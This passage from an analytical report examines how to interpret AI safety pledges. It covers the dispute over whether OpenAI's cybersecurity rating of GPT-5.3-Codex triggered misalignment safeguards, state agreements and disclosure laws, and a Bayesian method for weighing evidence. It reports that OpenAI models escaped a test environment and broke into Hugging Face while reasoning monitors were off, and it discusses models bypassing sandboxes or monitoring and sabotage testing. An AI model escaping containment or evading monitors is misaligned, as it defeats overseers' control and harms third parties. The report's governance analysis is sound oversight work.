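The phrase "in conjunction with", which OpenAI used in 2026, was already in its framework, in the column next to the disputed line. That column describes two risks. One is that a model would help attackers. The other, introduced with the words "In conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability", is that a model able to bypass sandboxes or monitoring could undermine OpenAI's control over every other danger. Under the framework, OpenAI chooses safeguards by working out how the associated risk could come about. If that risk requires autonomy, a model without autonomy arguably doesn't need the safeguards.

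However, when OpenAI wanted to limit a safeguard, it usually did so in the safeguard column. The disputed cybersecurity line is limited to "large-scale internal deployment", and the misuse safeguards for biology apply "before external deployment". Nothing in that column mentions autonomy. OpenAI separately covered models that have long-range autonomy and reach High in any tracked area in another table, which lists requiring a report on misalignment safeguards as a potential response. On OpenAI's reading, the cybersecurity line adds little to that entry except a firmer commitment.

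Appendix C.2, which the disputed line cites, helps to reconcile the two passages. There, OpenAI listed five claims that could establish that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm. One is "Lack of Autonomous Capability", for which the suggested evidence is tests showing that the model cannot act autonomously. Lack of autonomy is therefore a way to satisfy the requirement, and it would be odd to list it there if models without autonomy were exempt from the start.

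The 2023 framework is little help in interpreting the disputed line. Its single sentence on misalignment applied only to "critical" risk, the level above High. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review of the 2025 version, quotes that sentence. In the 2025 change log, OpenAI wrote that safeguards would be "tailored to the specific risks", which slightly favors OpenAI's reading, but it did not explain the disputed line.

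The review is also good evidence of how an informed reader understood the line before anyone had a stake in its meaning. The reviewer wrote that High cybersecurity capability "probably" triggers misalignment safeguards, but added in a footnote that "it's not clear" whether they apply only alongside long-range autonomy. So OpenAI was right that the wording was ambiguous, and Calvin was too confident, but the reviewer thought the critics' reading was more likely.

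The best reading is that High cybersecurity capability triggered the requirement, and that OpenAI could meet it by showing that the model lacked autonomy.

### Whether OpenAI showed a lack of autonomy

OpenAI told Nolan that GPT-5.3-Codex "did not demonstrate long-range autonomy capabilities" in proxy tests, and that internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. But OpenAI acknowledged in the system card that it had no "robust evaluations" for long-range autonomy. It also wrote that its monitoring of internal use, which reviewed activity only after the fact, would not be adequate for a formal report on internal safeguards.

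Other results in the system card complicate the claim. GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 8 for the previous Codex model, and OpenAI wrote that the model's performance suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The company could not rule out that the model could automate cyber operations from start to finish, an ability close to OpenAI's own definition of long-range autonomy. But the simulations lacked the defenses of a hardened target, and the security lab Irregular found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning multi-stage attacks under realistic constraints.

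OpenAI was uncertain about both the cybersecurity capability and the autonomy of GPT-5.3-Codex, but handled the two uncertainties differently. It rated the model High for cybersecurity because it could not rule that level out, but treated the model as lacking autonomy because its proxy tests had not shown any. The Midas Project objected that OpenAI could not prove the lack of autonomy, since an earlier, weaker model already led benchmarks for autonomous work. Apollo Research, which tested GPT-5.3-Codex for deception and sabotage, noted that the model's improved results "may reduce confidence in safety arguments that rely primarily on inability". But Apollo had told the model to commit sabotage in short tasks, so the tests don't show that it could act alone for long.

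OpenAI set itself a requirement at a "High standard", but its published evidence for meeting it is thin. This does not prove a violation, because the Safety Advisory Group may have had better evidence that OpenAI did not publish. A court would also have to decide who should benefit from the ambiguity. Judges often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it, but they can be reluctant to impose penalties under an unclear rule.

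### What officials have done

California's attorney general has not publicly taken a side. The office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the state's laws but could not confirm or deny an investigation. No enforcement action over the model is publicly known. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of OpenAI's restructuring, still described the violation as something "some have claimed".

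The same safeguard came up again in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that some experts doubted whether OpenAI had properly implemented its misalignment safeguards for large-scale internal deployment. OpenAI acknowledged that the monitors reading its models' reasoning had not been running on those tests.

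The break-in is an example of the danger described next to the disputed line, but it cannot show what OpenAI knew about GPT-5.3-Codex in February. It also exposed another gap in the wording, since OpenAI did not say whether running many copies of a model in a test counts as "internal deployment".

Other companies' frameworks have caused similar arguments. Google promises new evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". In February 2026 it updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning benchmark where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1 percent. Gallagher reports that Google first said its earlier tests still applied because Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro. But the promise depends on an update's performance, not on which model it runs on. Google later said it had carried out additional safety evaluations.

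### Which framework the law enforces

On May 28, 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and declared it to be the company's framework under SB 53. It is now unclear how much of the first document California can enforce. The new framework repeats the definition of High cybersecurity capability almost unchanged as "Tier 2", but omits the disputed line. OpenAI instead promises "appropriate safety mitigations" and covers internal use only "in some cases". That wording would make a breach much harder to show.

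The new document cannot settle the February dispute because it did not exist at the time. The Midas Project assumed that SB 53 made the Preparedness Framework binding, and OpenAI did not contest this in the answers that Nolan reported. In a lawsuit, the attorney general would have to establish which document OpenAI was using to comply with the law at the time.

In its May announcement, OpenAI (2026) wrote that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, including practices that go beyond the law. In the new framework, it wrote that the two documents "together describe OpenAI's practices". A critic could argue that this makes the Preparedness Framework part of the framework required by SB 53. OpenAI could answer that it named only the new document as its framework under that law. Even so, the Preparedness Framework has some legal weight, because SB 53 also bars misleading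 statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk in general.

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) as a voluntary policy. Anthropic wrote at the time that the law meant companies' transparency commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later", according to *Anthropic's Plan to Comply With State AI Law* (Wu, 2025). Two months later, Anthropic dropped its general promise to pause. SB 53 probably did not require Anthropic to explain the change, because the promise was in the RSP.

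### OpenAI's agreements with two attorneys general

OpenAI also made promises to the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025 it reorganized its business as a public benefit corporation (a for-profit company with a stated public mission) controlled by OpenAI's nonprofit. The attorneys general allowed this in return for 20 concessions, which appear in a memorandum of understanding with California and a statement of no objection from Delaware.

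Unlike OpenAI's compute pledge, the agreements have numbered paragraphs and officials who can object. But the meaning of some passages is still uncertain, as Not For Private Gain found when it reviewed the agreements in September 2026.

| Paragraph (California / Delaware) | What OpenAI agreed | What is unclear |
|---|---|---|
| 8 / 6 | On safety and security issues, the company's directors consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests | Which decisions are "safety and security" issues |
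| 9 / 7 | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee has a contractual right of approval over such actions | What the unpublished contract covers |
| 13 / 11 | The company gives the nonprofit personnel and resources | How much support the nonprofit needs for oversight |
| 15 / 13 | Independent directors make up most of the company's board | Whether running a major customer of OpenAI makes a director less independent |

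Not For Private Gain reads the agreements as requiring the nonprofit to oversee the company actively. It lists OpenAI as "potentially noncompliant" with paragraph 8, partly because of the Hugging Face break-in. But that paragraph governs what directors may consider, and a bad safety decision does not prove that they were thinking about profit. Records of what the directors discussed would be much better evidence.

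The review also criticizes Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, for testifying in Musk v. Altman that the company "ensures safety" while the nonprofit is a "grantmaking organization". Taylor was asked whether the nonprofit had staff for AI safety research, which the review accepts the nonprofit was not designed to do. Without that context, his answer sounds like a denial that the nonprofit has an oversight role.

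Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, gave more useful testimony. He said the committee had twice formally requested a delay to a model and had met no resistance. Paragraph 11 of the California agreement lets the committee require safety measures, including halting a release. The delays suggest that OpenAI accepts this power in practice, although Kolter's word "requested" leaves some doubt about whether the committee was giving orders.

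The agreements also affect the OpenAI Charter's promise to stop competing with a safety-conscious rival and assist it. The review says in one place that the company must adopt the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission, and in another that it must publish the Charter. If OpenAI agreed to adopt it, the attorneys general have good grounds to ask how the company would keep the promise, but their grounds would be much weaker if it agreed only to publish it. Anyone relying on this point should quote the agreements, not the review.

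Calvin co-wrote the review, so its remarks on GPT-5.3-Codex are not independent of the earlier criticism. Some terms need no interpretation, such as the requirement that, within a year of the restructuring, a second director sit only on the nonprofit's board. OpenAI had not named that director by September 2026, and the deadline was in late October.

### The record the law creates

SB 53 requires large developers to explain changes to their frameworks, and the European Union's code of practice requires the same of its signatories.

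| Record | SB 53 | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Changes and reasons | After a material change, publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days | Add a changelog saying how and why the framework changed, with a version number and date |
| Retained material | Keep any information removed from published documents for five years | Keep earlier versions of a model's documentation until ten years after the model goes on the market |
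| Access for officials | Send California's emergency services office summaries of risk assessments on internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule | Give the EU's AI Office the unredacted framework, and each update, within five business days of confirming it |

New York's legislature passed a stricter bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. That text required developers to keep an unredacted copy of their safety protocol, with "records and dates of any updates or revisions", for as long as a model was deployed plus five years. The attorney general could see the protocol on request, with only the redactions that federal law required. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027, so the June text is a poor guide to what developers must do. *Toward a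 Federal Framework*, a study of such laws by the research institute CSIS, found that the states' most ambitious proposals had failed, while modest ones that mirror industry practice had passed.

These rules make it harder for a developer to weaken a framework without telling anyone, which Stelling and colleagues found some companies had done. But under SB 53 the developer first decides whether a change is "material", and the law does not clearly require a reason for each deleted sentence. When Anthropic rewrote its framework in 2024, it explained many of its changes but not the removal of its promise to define ASL-4. A general justification of that kind might satisfy SB 53.

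Readers still need web archives because SB 53 makes developers publish the new text but does not make them keep old versions online. Under the EU code, officials receive the full framework, but signatories only have to publish a summary, and only if publishing it is necessary to assess or reduce risk. OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework as that summary, so European officials may be interpreting a longer text than the public can see.

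California has also settled much of the timing question that the Seoul signatories left open. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains that developers must post a report before or when they make a new frontier model available to third parties. The law's definition of "deploy" excludes access given mainly to develop or evaluate a model. A company could try to use that exception for an "experimental" release, but would struggle to do so for a model offered to all its free users.

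Officials will also learn more about accidents. Developers generally have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to also require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing.

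These records show what a developer published, when it changed the text and what reason it gave, but not why it first chose a phrase. An email from April 2025 about whether the misalignment safeguards depended on autonomy could show what OpenAI intended. Neither SB 53 nor the EU code requires a developer to keep drafts of its framework, though investigators or parties to a lawsuit could demand any that survive.

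## Weighing the evidence together

Without drafts, working out what a pledge meant requires combining sources that are incomplete and often in conflict. Working in a fixed order makes it harder to pick a reading first and then collect reasons for it.

### A procedure

1. Write down the rival readings before looking for evidence. Split the pledge into separate questions, such as who could use the compute and by when, and give each question its own readings. Include the developer's reading and the critics', each precise enough to check conduct against. Add the possibility that nobody ever settled the point.
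2. Fix the text and its date. Quote from a dated copy, and if two passages in the same document differ, record both.
3. List what each reading predicts. If OpenAI had promised its compute to the Superalignment team, for example, Jan Leike would probably have agreed when an interviewer assumed so. An item that every reading predicts equally well cannot help to choose between them, however striking it is.
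4. Grade each source for closeness and interest. Someone who wrote the words is closer than someone who heard about them from an author, who is closer than someone who only read them. Interest means what the person stood to gain from the answer when giving it. Leike's 2023 interviews do well on both counts, whereas an executive answering senators a year later may know the facts but has a company to defend.
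5. Report a finding on each question, with a level of confidence. A pledge can be clear about its purpose and hopelessly unclear about its amount, and a single verdict would hide the difference.

A finding of "never settled" needs evidence that the people who should have known the answer gave different answers at the time, or none. "Unknown" means only that the evidence hasn't surfaced. One of Kahn's sources said the Superalignment team never learned which schedule applied to the 20 percent. That supports "never settled" with only moderate confidence, since executives may have had a schedule they didn't share. An internal budget from 2023 that included a formula would overturn the finding.

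### Likelihood ratios

A likelihood ratio is the probability of a piece of evidence if one reading is true, divided by its probability if another is. *A Fully Specified Bayes Factor Range for Hypothesis Testing and Sensitivity Analysis* (López, Bowers and Gajardo Cooper, 2026) illustrates this with a coin that is either fair or rigged to land tails 75 percent of the time. The chance of ten tails in a row is 5.6 percent with the rigged coin and about 0.1 percent with the fair one. Such a run is unlikely with either coin, but it is strong evidence of rigging because it is about 58 times as likely with the rigged one.

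The same arithmetic applies to readings of a pledge. Suppose an investigator thinks two readings equally likely, then finds an email that is three times as probable under the first as under the second. The odds are now 3 to 1 for the first reading, a probability of 75 percent. If a second item favors the first reading by 4 to 1, the odds become 12 to 1, or about 92 percent.

Multiplying like this is correct only if the items are independent under each reading. Two colleagues who separately remember the same instruction provide two items of evidence, but if one is repeating the other, they provide something closer to one.

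### Who was to benefit from OpenAI's compute

OpenAI's July 2023 pledge can be read as promising compute to the Superalignment team, to superintelligence alignment work by any team, or to all of OpenAI's safety work. The example below is about which of these OpenAI intended at launch.

An investigator who wanted the public meaning would instead look at launch coverage, where the South China Morning Post and Shapira described the purpose of the compute differently.

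The percentages in the table are invented to show the method. Each is a guess at how probable the evidence would be if a given reading of the pledge were correct.

| Evidence | If for the team | If for superintelligence alignment by any team | If for all safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| The summary of OpenAI's launch post, which gives the compute to "this effort" just after mentioning the new team | 60% | 40% | 10% |
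| The body of the post, which gives it to superintelligence alignment and expects "many teams to contribute" | 10% | 40% | 5% |
| Leike's interviews of July 2023, including the one with Filan | 5% | 40% | 10% |
| OpenAI's account in 2024, including the post by Altman that NDTV reproduced | 20% | 20% | 60% |

OpenAI's 2024 account, in the last row, favors the broad reading by only 3 to 1. A company that had promised compute for all its safety work would very likely say so when senators asked, but one that had promised something narrower and fallen short would also have a reason to describe the promise broadly.

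Because the three readings start out equally likely, the investigator can multiply the numbers down each column. The results are 60,000 for the team, 1,280,000 for superintelligence alignment and 30,000 for all safety work, or about 4, 93 and 2 percent of the total.

The order of the items does not affect the result, but adding them one at a time shows which ones matter. After the summary alone, the team reading is the most probable, at 55 percent. The body of the post lowers it to 27 percent and raises superintelligence alignment to 71 percent. Leike's interviews raise superintelligence alignment to 95 percent, and the 2024 account lowers it to 93 percent.

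### Changing the assumptions

Leike helped write the launch post, so his interviews are not independent of it. He would probably have repeated the post's description of the purpose even if Altman privately had something else in mind. The strictest way to correct for this is to ignore the interviews altogether.

Someone could also object that the summary deserves more weight than the body, since more people read it and companies choose its words carefully. To test this, the investigator can make the summary much stronger evidence for the team by changing its percentages to 80, 20 and 5, and weaken the body's evidence by changing its percentages to 20, 40 and 10.

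| Version | The team | Superintelligence alignment by any team | All safety work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original percentages | 4% | 93% | 2% |
| Leike's interviews ignored | 26% | 68% | 6% |
| Summary weighted above the body | 19% | 77% | 4% |
| Both changes | 63% | 31% | 6% |

The team reading is better supported only if the investigator makes both changes, and ignoring Leike completely goes too far, because his answer to Rob Wiblin on this question was more explicit than anything in the post. Still, anyone who distrusts his interviews and thinks the summary should take priority has a coherent case for the team reading.

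The broad reading does badly in every version. Under the original percentages, it would be as probable as superintelligence alignment only if OpenAI's 2024 account favored it by 128 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. A ratio that high would mean OpenAI was extremely unlikely to give that account unless it was true, which is hard to believe of a company answering a public accusation.

*OpenAI's Approach to Frontier Risk* (OpenAI, 2023) is an example of how to add later evidence. This October 2023 update for the Bletchley summit restated the pledge. It first described OpenAI's investment in the Superalignment team, then said the company planned to put 20 percent of the compute it had secured by June 2023 toward "this effort". That phrase is as ambiguous as it was in the July summary. But the update also described the Safety Systems team and a new Preparedness team, which was to track dangers such as cyberattacks,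 without connecting the 20 percent to either.

If the probability of the restatement is 50, 40 and 5 percent under the three readings, the broad reading falls from about 2 percent to 0.3 percent. The team reading rises slightly, to between 5 and 6 percent. Even this may overstate the restatement's value as evidence, because whoever wrote it may have copied the July post.

### Do the numbers give false precision?

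A figure like 93 percent came from a dozen guesses, although it looks like a measurement. López and colleagues show how much such guesses can matter in process tracing, a method political scientists use to test explanations of a single case. In their example, a researcher has 12 observations about why a democracy collapsed. Nine suggest that elites helped an authoritarian leader into power, and three suggest that weak institutions were to blame. One of the nine is a secret memo that describes the elites' plan.

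The researcher judges that the memo favors the first explanation by 50 to 1, and that each other observation favors one side by 5 to 1. The combined odds are 156,250 to 1 for the elites. A colleague accepts the same 12 observations but thinks the memo favors the first explanation by only 2 to 1 and each of the others favors its side by only 1.5 to 1, which gives combined odds of about 15 to 1.

López and colleagues propose relying on the count instead, because the two people agree on it. They consider how probable a nine-to-three split would be if most of the evidence that anyone could find favored the first explanation, and how probable it would be if most did not. They calculate the ratio of these probabilities twice, once treating both explanations alike and once giving the rival every benefit of the doubt. For nine to three, the ratios are about 21 to 1 and 2.7 to 1. This passes their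 test, which requires at least 20 to 1 in the first calculation and better than even odds in the second.

OpenAI's pledge would not pass. Three of the four original items of evidence favor reading it as covering superintelligence alignment, and one favors reading it as covering all safety work. The same formulas give odds of only 4.3 to 1 and 1.3 to 1. Most of the confidence in the worked example therefore comes from judgments about how strong each item is, and anyone who rejects those judgments should also reject the 93 percent figure.

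It is still worth estimating how strong each piece of evidence is, because simply counting the pieces gives a company's defense of itself the same weight as an author's explanation from before the dispute. Conclusions stated in words also depend on estimates of strength, but phrases like "strongly suggests" make those estimates harder to find. When the estimates are numbers in a table, a critic can point to the row that seems wrong and work out whether correcting it would change the conclusion.

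The final report should present the result as approximate. In the example, a fair summary is that OpenAI probably meant the pledge to cover superintelligence alignment work by any team, and very probably did not mean it to cover all safety work. The investigator should publish the table of changed assumptions with this summary.

### Scoring 16 companies on undefined promises

Wang and colleagues faced undefined wording on a much larger scale when they scored 16 companies on 30 yes-or-no indicators drawn from the White House commitments. They gave a company one point for each indicator that its own published documents showed it had met, and zero otherwise. They did not use press reports or leaks.

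Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations and agreed on 363 of them, or 75.6 percent. If they had scored by coin toss, they would have agreed on about half. The whole group then discussed the disagreements and settled each score. The researchers say that a core source of disagreement was ambiguous wording and doubt about how it applied to each company.

The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI came first with 83.3 percent and Apple last with 13.3 percent, though Apple had signed only about five months before the cutoff at the end of 2024. The top six companies were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association.

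These scores depend on several decisions about what the promises meant.

- Where the wording was vague, one constructive step was enough, even if the company's other conduct pointed the other way. Meta got the point for protecting children because it worked with two child-safety organizations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse. Someone who read "protecting children" as a promise about a company's whole record might have scored Meta zero.
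- Other wording got a stricter reading. Meta said it had met the commitment to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers counted only information that went beyond public disclosure. They also decided that Adobe's research on fairness was not "AI safety research".
- A company with no audio or image models scored full marks for watermarking them. This helped to make watermarking the highest-scoring commitment, at 92.2 percent. The average among the eight companies that did make such models was 83.9 percent.
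- Silence scored zero. Except in the commitment on public reporting, the companies had not promised to publish what they did, so a zero for detecting insider threats, for example, means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence. It does not mean that the company broke its promise.

One company's score can noticeably change an average. The study's average for protecting model weights is 17 percent in the abstract and 22.9 percent in the results. Palantir's score, which is zero in the introduction and 100 percent in the detailed table, would account for exactly this difference.

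The researchers developed some of their criteria while scoring, as disagreements came up. That is understandable with wording this vague, but it lets the evidence influence the reading, so an investigator should write down the readings before scoring. The researchers published every score with a justification, so anyone who prefers another reading can rescore the companies.

A yes-or-no scale also cannot record that a commitment's meaning was never settled. Wang and colleagues doubt whether commitments as broad as "advancing privacy" are meaningful. Their scores are useful for comparing how much companies have disclosed, but a low score is weak evidence of a broken promise.

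### Common errors

Four mistakes come up repeatedly in disputes about pledges, and OpenAI's compute pledge has invited all of them.

- Judging old words by later events. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* describes a cost that OpenAI took on in 2026, which cannot show that the company meant to include monitoring in its 20 percent in 2023.
- Quoting a paraphrase as the text. Five U.S. senators asked OpenAI about compute for "research on AI safety", a phrase that does not appear in the launch post. A company's own later summary can mislead too. According to ConductAtlas, which annotates companies' policies, OpenAI's safety standards page mentions the 20 percent without defining the period.
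- Treating repetition as corroboration. Quartz repeated the Fortune report on the team's compute, and OODA Loop carried an account from one "person from that team", who may also have been among Kahn's half a dozen sources. The three articles may therefore rest on the same six people.
- Taking non-delivery as proof of meaning. The Superalignment team's shortage of compute would be at least as likely if OpenAI had meant several teams to share the 20 percent, so it is not evidence that the compute belonged to one team.
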